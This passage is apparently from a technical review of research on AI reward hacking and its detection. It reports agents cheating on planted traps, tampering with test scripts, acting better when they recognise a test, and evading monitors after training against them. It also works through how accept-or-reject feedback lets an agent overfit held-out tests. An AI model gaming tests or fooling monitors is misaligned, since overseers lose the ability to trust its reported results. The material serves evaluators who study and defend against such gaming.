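*ImpossibleBench* reports weaker results for model judges. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 read the logs of runs that had passed impossible tasks. The judges flagged 86% to 89% of these runs on LiveCodeBench. On the larger SWE-bench projects, Sonnet 4 flagged 42% to 50% and Opus 4 flagged 57% to 65%. In one run that Opus 4 missed, the agent called behaviour that contradicted the specification "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted this explanation. The near-perfect results in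 *EvilGenie* may therefore hold only for short programs.

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested judges on TRACE, a dataset of 517 coding sessions. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions, and three software engineers checked them. 268 sessions contain at least one of 54 kinds of hack, and the other 249 contain no hacks.

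The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it read one session at a time and 63% when it compared groups of sessions. By the paper's own definition, these figures are macro F1 scores, although it also describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising hacks and one for recognising honest sessions. Tossing a coin would score about 50% on the whole dataset, so 45% is very poor. A judge that never raised a false alarm would score 45% by finding about one hack in eight, and 63% by finding about one in three. These fractions are only a rough guide to GPT-5.2's results, because it may have raised false alarms and the mix of sessions varied between groups.

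The judges often cleared a session because the user had accepted the result or because the agent had been open about its actions. They also tended to treat degenerate programs as bad engineering rather than hacks. They were better at naming the type of hack when it involved changing or targeting tests than when it involved leaked information or misuse of tools. The judges did better when more of the sessions in a group were honest, perhaps because honest sessions show what normal work looks like, as a trusted baseline does. The verdict was binary in both settings, so the improvement came from giving the judge more to compare.

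Judges can also mistake failure for success when no agent is gaming the test. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, studied customer-service agents that may end a conversation with a polished confirmation even though the booking has failed. When a judge credits such a run, they call it a false pass. They argue that false passes are worse than false failures, because a false pass can put a broken agent into use, while a false failure usually requires only another attempt.

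False passes matter even more when a loop keeps every attempt that passes. Suppose a fifth of an agent's attempts succeed and the judge passes 90% of those. If the judge also passes 17.3% of the failed attempts, 43% of the attempts the loop keeps are failures. Cutting the false-pass rate to 11.5% lowers that share to 34%.

Quinn and colleagues measured false-pass rates for a generic judge and for one whose written criteria they had optimised against known outcomes. The generic judge passed nine failed runs out of 52, and the optimised judge passed six. That is a reduction of a third, although they describe it as roughly a half. The difference is only three runs, and a single small model served as both agent and judge, so the study is better evidence that false passes occur than that the new criteria prevent them.

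### What a rate refers to

Each trial in these benchmarks usually ends in yes or no, but a rate over 349 trials can take 350 values. If one version of an agent triggers 5% of 349 independent traps and a later version triggers 10%, the difference is about 2.5 standard errors. A suite of binary traps is therefore also a continuous metric. It differs from an ordinary speed test because it checks for an action that honest work doesn't involve.

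The rate also depends on the scenarios. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December. It says it funds these public evaluations itself, although it also does private evaluations for AI developers. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward-hacking rate, 0.8% over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan gives the lowest rate as 0.7% and names the model "GPT6-Astra", so the two accounts may be based on slightly different versions of the results.

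Three models appear in both the tracker's press coverage and CheatBench.

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest rate of the three models in both CheatBench and the tracker, but its CheatBench rate is nearly three times its tracker rate. Neither figure is its "true" rate of gaming. In CheatBench, it cheated in 62% of mathematical research tasks and never in five other categories. Without mathematics, its average would be 5.6% instead of 11.2%. Grok 4.7 cheats more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash in CheatBench but less often in the tracker. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* presents Grok's 78% as a "cheat probability" for businesses choosing a model, but the figure doesn't predict how often Grok would cheat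 on a company's own work.

Using few scenarios adds uncertainty about how often an agent games. If each of 25 scenarios were run once, a single hack would give a rate of 4%, so a rate of 0.8% must come from several runs per scenario. Repeating a scenario gives little information about other scenarios. Even if an agent never games in 25 randomly chosen scenarios, it could still game in up to about 11% of similar ones (95% upper bound).

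### Shortcuts nobody planted, and agents that recognise a test

A trap detects only the shortcut its designer thought of. Phan and colleagues say that a low score shows only that the agent didn't take the opportunities they planted. Wen and colleagues, for example, couldn't have set traps for their research agents' hacks, because they hadn't predicted any of them.

An agent may also avoid a trap because it isn't capable enough to find it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less in CheatBench than newer models did, partly because they found fewer of the planted clues. They were also less likely to use the clues they did find, so capability doesn't fully explain the difference. Evaluators can separate the two effects by reporting how often an agent found the clue as well as how often it cheated.

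The rates are a poor measure of damage. In some CheatBench tasks, reading the first line of an answer file counts the same as copying the whole answer. In *EvilGenie*, Gemini's altered test script counts as a hack even though the user received a correct program. A company that wants to know how much it has lost still needs a graded measure of the target, such as the slowdown on held-out files.

Agents that recognise a test may behave better during it than in ordinary work. Suppose an agent games 40% of the time in ordinary work, but recognises nine tests out of ten and doesn't game those. Its measured rate of gaming would be 4%, the same as for an agent that never recognises a test and games 4% of the time.

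Phan and colleagues looked for this effect and found that agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs in which they said they suspected a test of their honesty, compared with 62.3% of the other runs. Suspicion therefore doesn't reliably prevent cheating, but it may still have an effect that this comparison hides, because an agent that finds the planted clue has both more reason to be suspicious and more opportunity to cheat. Agents may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to evade monitors.

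OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show. It also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own use of Codex, in which a monitor raised roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour against Astra as against the earlier model Sol. Tasks from everyday work should be harder to recognise as tests, and they can contain shortcuts that nobody planted. But they lack a built-in signal that only gaming can trigger, so the comparison depends on how well the monitor distinguishes gaming from honest work.

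## When the detecting metric is itself used for selection

A monitor like the one OpenAI ran on its Codex tasks can compare two finished models. Developers may also want to put such a monitor inside the selection loop and discard every version it flags. This removes some gaming but also changes what the monitor's results mean.

Suppose 20 of 100 versions of an agent game their tests, and the detector flags 18 of them and no honest versions. If the loop discards the flagged versions, 2 of the remaining 82 still game, so the rate of gaming falls from 20% to 2.4%. But the detector misses both of those versions, so its detection rate falls from 90% to zero. If they also have the best scores, the loop will build on them, and gaming can spread without the detector flagging it.

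Once the loop uses the detector for selection, the detector becomes part of the proxy, because the loop favours versions that score well without setting it off. An AUROC measured before selection doesn't apply to the versions that remain afterwards. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can produce gaming that the monitor no longer detects.

### What accept-or-reject decisions reveal

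Held-out tests weaken in a similar way, even if the agent never sees the tests or its scores on them. Suppose the company wants a program that predicts which orders customers will return. Half of all orders come back and nothing in the data predicts which, so every program is right 50% of the time on new orders. The company holds out 400 past orders and tells the agent only whether each rule it proposes was right on more than half of them.

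The agent writes 99 arbitrary rules based on things like the digits of the order number. It keeps the accepted rules and reverses the rejected ones, so each is right on about 52% of the held-out orders. As its 100th proposal, it submits a program that takes a majority vote of the 99 rules. Because the small advantages add up, the program is right on about 65% of the held-out orders.

The table compares this strategy with keeping the best of many arbitrary rules, as in best-of-n sampling.

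| Proposals | Held-out score of the best single rule | Held-out score of the majority vote | Accuracy on new orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 55% | 50% |
| 100 | 56% | 65% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 90% | 50% |

With m proposals and n held-out tests, the majority vote overstates accuracy by roughly 0.32·√(m/n) until the measured accuracy gets close to 100%. To keep the error below one percentage point over 100 proposals, the company would need about 100,000 held-out orders for the majority vote, but only about 16,000 for choosing the best single rule. With 1,000 proposals, it would need about 1 million for the majority vote and 26,000 for the best single rule.

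*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) describes this difference in general terms. If an analyst fixes m questions about a dataset in advance, the amount of data needed for accurate answers grows only with log m. If each question can depend on earlier answers, and those answers are exact averages, that amount can grow in proportion to m. Adding independent noise to each answer reduces this to roughly √m.

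An ordinary analysis can cause the same problem without any attempt to exploit the tests. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which an analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes, none of which predicted the labels. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same direction in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. About 500 attributes should pass this check by chance. A classifier that combined 500 of them had an accuracy of over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%.

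Competition organisers face this problem when teams repeatedly submit entries to a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes showing a team a new score only when an entry clearly beats its previous best. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that gets around this rule by tracking which feature caused the last jump in the published score. A selection loop that keeps only improvements reveals similar information, because the agent learns from each acceptance which change helped.

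### Counting the possible replies

An evaluator can limit the damage by limiting what the agent could have learned. Suppose the agent could receive H different sequences of replies. For any given set of random choices, it can then end up with at most H different final programs. The final program's held-out score is within τ of its true score, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of independent held-out tests is at least

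n = ln(2H/δ) / (2τ²).

Dwork and colleagues use a version of this argument for their second algorithm, SparseValidate, which gives only yes-or-no answers. The table shows how many tests are needed to keep the error within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

| What the agent learns from the held-out tests | Possible sequences of replies | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 740 |
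| 10 yes-or-no results | 1,024 | 2,100 |
| 99 decisions, with at most 7 acceptances | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 5,400 |
| 99 decisions, with any number of acceptances | 6.3 × 10²⁹ | 14,500 |
| 99 scores to three decimal places | about 10²⁹⁷ | 138,000 |

These are worst-case figures, and an agent that ignores the replies will overfit much less. But a graded score gives the agent, as well as the evaluator, more information than a pass/fail verdict does. Protecting a held-out set therefore takes almost ten times as many tests with a continuous metric in this example.

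### How Thresholdout works and what it costs

Thresholdout, the main algorithm of Dwork and colleagues, reveals the held-out score only when it differs noticeably from the visible one. In the steps below, Lap(σ) is random noise from a Laplace distribution that is symmetric around zero, with its spread set by σ.

1. The evaluator chooses a tolerance T, a noise level σ and a budget B. The algorithm sets a noisy threshold of T + Lap(2σ).
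2. The agent submits a program, and the algorithm computes its average scores on the visible and held-out tests.
3. If the gap, in either direction, is no larger than the threshold plus fresh noise of Lap(4σ), the algorithm returns the visible score. The agent learns only that the two scores are close.
4. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the held-out score plus noise of Lap(σ), reduces the budget by one and draws a new threshold.
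5. Once the budget is zero, the algorithm gives no more answers.

Suppose the tolerance is 4 percentage points. A program that scores 80% on the visible tests and 79% on the held-out tests will usually get the answer 80%. One that scores 98% and 60% will get an answer near 60% and use one unit of the budget.

The noise ensures that changing any single held-out test would barely change the probability of any answer. This property, *differential privacy*, originally protected individuals in a dataset. Here it prevents the agent from learning enough about particular tests to fit its program to them. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the classifier from overfitting. When 20 attributes did predict the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

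One cost is precision, because an answer can be wrong by about the tolerance. Another is the budget, which an agent that often overfits will soon exhaust. The proof also requires a great deal of data. For a small budget, the number of held-out tests in the theorem comes to

n = 1,536 · B · ln(4m/δ) / τ².

With 100 proposals, a budget of 10, an error of five points and 95% confidence, this comes to about 55 million tests. Using 1,660 fresh tests for each proposal would give the same accuracy with 166,000 tests in total. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the constants in their proof for direct use, and 10,000 held-out examples were enough in their experiment. Thresholdout suits very long runs in which few proposals overfit, because the number of tests it needs grows only with log m.

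Thresholdout also can't detect a weakness that the visible and held-out tests share, such as every sales file listing its orders by date. The two scores then agree, so the algorithm confirms the visible one.

### A loop that selects on held-out grades

AIDE², another project from Weco, uses held-out scores to improve a research agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent edits code for a task and sees its score on public data. After spending a fixed amount of money, it chooses one solution, which the system scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score over tasks in machine learning, heuristic algorithms and the design of agent software.

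In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the code of the best one so far. The rewrite replaces that version only if its private grade is higher. The language models stay fixed, so any improvement must come from the surrounding code.

In the main run, which lasted eight days, the loop accepted seven of 99 proposals. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Across three runs, about a quarter of the graded but rejected rewrites had beaten the current version on the public score. Selecting on the private grade therefore stopped many changes that a loop using public scores would have accepted.

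The inner agent never sees the private grades, but the outer-loop agent does, so for the outer loop they are visible scores. Part of the rise may be luck. If all 100 versions were equally good and the random error in each grade had a standard deviation of 0.01, the best would still score about 0.025 above the average. The total gain was three times that, but the seven accepted steps averaged 0.011, so some of them could be due to chance.

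Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used for selection. MLE-Bench covers machine learning competitions, FML-Bench covers changes to research code, and WeatherBench 2 covers weather forecasting. Higher scores are better, and the margins are one standard error.

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
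| Agent from step 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Agent from step 85 | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Engineers' agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6% ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, which is good evidence that much of the improvement was real. The weather forecasting result is especially informative because the selection tasks included nothing like it, although that benchmark has only one task. The gains from the later steps are less certain, since the agent from step 47 did about as well as the final one on three of the benchmarks.

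### Less gaming after self-improvement

The researchers also measured gaming on GPU kernels, another kind of task that the loop hadn't used for selection. They followed Weco's earlier kernel study but used a different criterion. They counted a result as gaming if the kernel ran more than 1.02 times as fast when tested alone, but crashed or kept less than half of that speed-up when used to train a complete model.

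The rate of gaming fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. The fall is evidence that self-optimisation need not increase gaming. Selection on private grades plausibly explains it, because an agent that exploits the public score tends to choose solutions with poor private scores. Selection therefore penalised gaming that didn't carry over to the private data, even though the grade never measured gaming directly.

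However, the rates cover only 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program. The fall from 55% to 32% is from 21 pairs to 12, or about 2.1 standard errors if the results were independent. The difference from the engineers' agent is only three pairs. The rates also come from a single lineage of agents in the main run. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites, but the reported gaming rates don't cover them.

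Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites reduced gaming. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that solutions will face private tests, which may have helped. The agent also penalises solutions whose scores differ from those of the other top candidates, but when the researchers replayed this rule on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose.

Another rewrite fixed a scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. The repair probably made the grade more accurate, but it may also have raised the grade without making the agent better at research. The repair also suggests that the agent's code could affect the script that graded it.

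Noise could also make the loop accept a false improvement. The loop grades each version only once, although it averages several runs of each task. If a worse agent gets a high grade by chance, the loop edits that agent next, and better agents may fail to beat its grade. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that one noisy comparison could derail the rest of the search.

### Every score rises while the agent gets worse

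A loop can also go wrong without noise, leaks or tricks. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a series of programs for 2k tasks with a time limit. The true score counts the tasks a program eventually solves, while the timed score counts only those it solves within the limit.

The first program solves every task, but too slowly to finish any in time. Each new version solves one of the slow tasks quickly and stops solving another. The table shows the case k = 5.

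| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A loop that accepts every change that raises the timed score will accept all k changes. The timed score rises from 0 to k, while the true score falls from 2k to k. More tests with the same time limit wouldn't reveal the loss, because slow solutions and missing ones both count as failures.

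A longer time limit would reveal the drift, provided the slow solutions can finish within that limit. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed budget for each round and an occasional re-evaluation with a larger one. They don't say how fast the true score could fall if the agent adapts to the schedule of re-evaluations. The construction proves that such drift can happen, but doesn't show how often it does in practice.

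In a similar check, Srikanth and colleagues raised the budget for each run from $5 to $20 on two of their benchmarks. The final agent generally kept its lead over the starting agent with three language models, although with the strongest model on MLE-Bench the two were within one standard error of each other. This makes it less likely that the improvement depended on the small budget used for selection.

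### Statistical gates on acceptance

A loop that accepts every higher score will accept many changes that scored higher by luck. *PACE*, by the independent researcher ZayxShawn (2026), proposes a stricter rule. The rule compares the old and new versions on the same tests and ignores tests where both pass or both fail. Starting with a stake of 1, it multiplies the stake by 1.5 whenever only the new version passes and by 0.5 whenever only the old one does. It accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight tests that only the new version passes.

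If the new version is no better, each bet is at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds even if the evaluator checks after every test and stops as soon as the stake is high enough.

In experiments with no large improvement available, a loop that accepted every change that raised the score made 13 to 21 false changes per run, while PACE made almost none. The experiments used small language models, only 40 reused tests and five repetitions. PACE's guarantee applies to each proposal separately, so a run with 99 useless proposals could still accept about five. The guarantee doesn't cover the effect of using the same tests to guide later proposals.

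*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) introduces TRUST, a method that controls errors over the whole run by limiting the expected share of accepted changes that make the agent unacceptably worse. Across three benchmarks and two language models, TRUST reduced the average share of accepted changes that were inferior from 45.59% to 2.78%.

TRUST's guarantee assumes a limit on how much reusing tests inflates a new version's score. If the agent overfits more than this, the guarantee no longer holds. The method also tolerates a small loss from each accepted change, so with a tolerance of one percentage point, seven changes could together lower performance by almost seven points without breaking the guarantee. *SGM* (2025) is stricter and aims to limit the chance of accepting even one change that isn't an improvement. Gao and colleagues argue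 that this kind of control makes a gate more likely to reject useful changes.

These gates test whether a rise in the score is real, not whether the score measures the right thing. A statistical gate on the visible tests in *SpecBench* would have accepted the lookup table in place of the C compiler. It would also have accepted every step in the construction by Moser and colleagues, because the timed score does rise.

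### Comparing the remedies

The test counts in this table again assume 100 proposals, an error of at most five percentage points and 95% confidence.

| Remedy | Cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Measure that never affects selection | About 740 tests, which can't help the loop choose | Anything the measure doesn't cover, and all gaming until someone checks |
| Fresh tests for each proposal | About 166,000 tests | Weaknesses that all tests of this kind share |
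| Occasional audits with a larger budget | A few expensive evaluations | Gaming between audits, and losses that only an even larger budget would reveal |
| Statistical gate on acceptance | Some useful changes rejected or delayed | Tricks that reliably raise the score |

The cost of fresh tests depends on the task. ZayxShawn objects that an agent rarely has a steady supply of new labelled data. But the company in the sales-report example still has its original program, which is slow but correct. It can generate new files and run the program on them to get the expected reports, so fresh tests cost little more than the computing time. Tests that need expert judgement cost much more.

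Fresh tests and statistical gates mainly protect against chance and overfitting. To find a shared weakness, evaluators need a different kind of check, such as the external benchmarks for AIDE², a longer time limit or human code review. Using these checks sparingly keeps costs down and gives the agent fewer chances to adapt to them.

A measure also stays out of selection only if nobody acts on it during the run. If developers return to an earlier version because an audit looks bad, the audit has affected selection. A few such decisions are acceptable if the agent learns nothing else from the audit. By the earlier calculation, ten yes-or-no decisions raise the number of tests needed from 740 to about 2,100. If the developers instead show the agent detailed scores after every version, the audit becomes another visible test.
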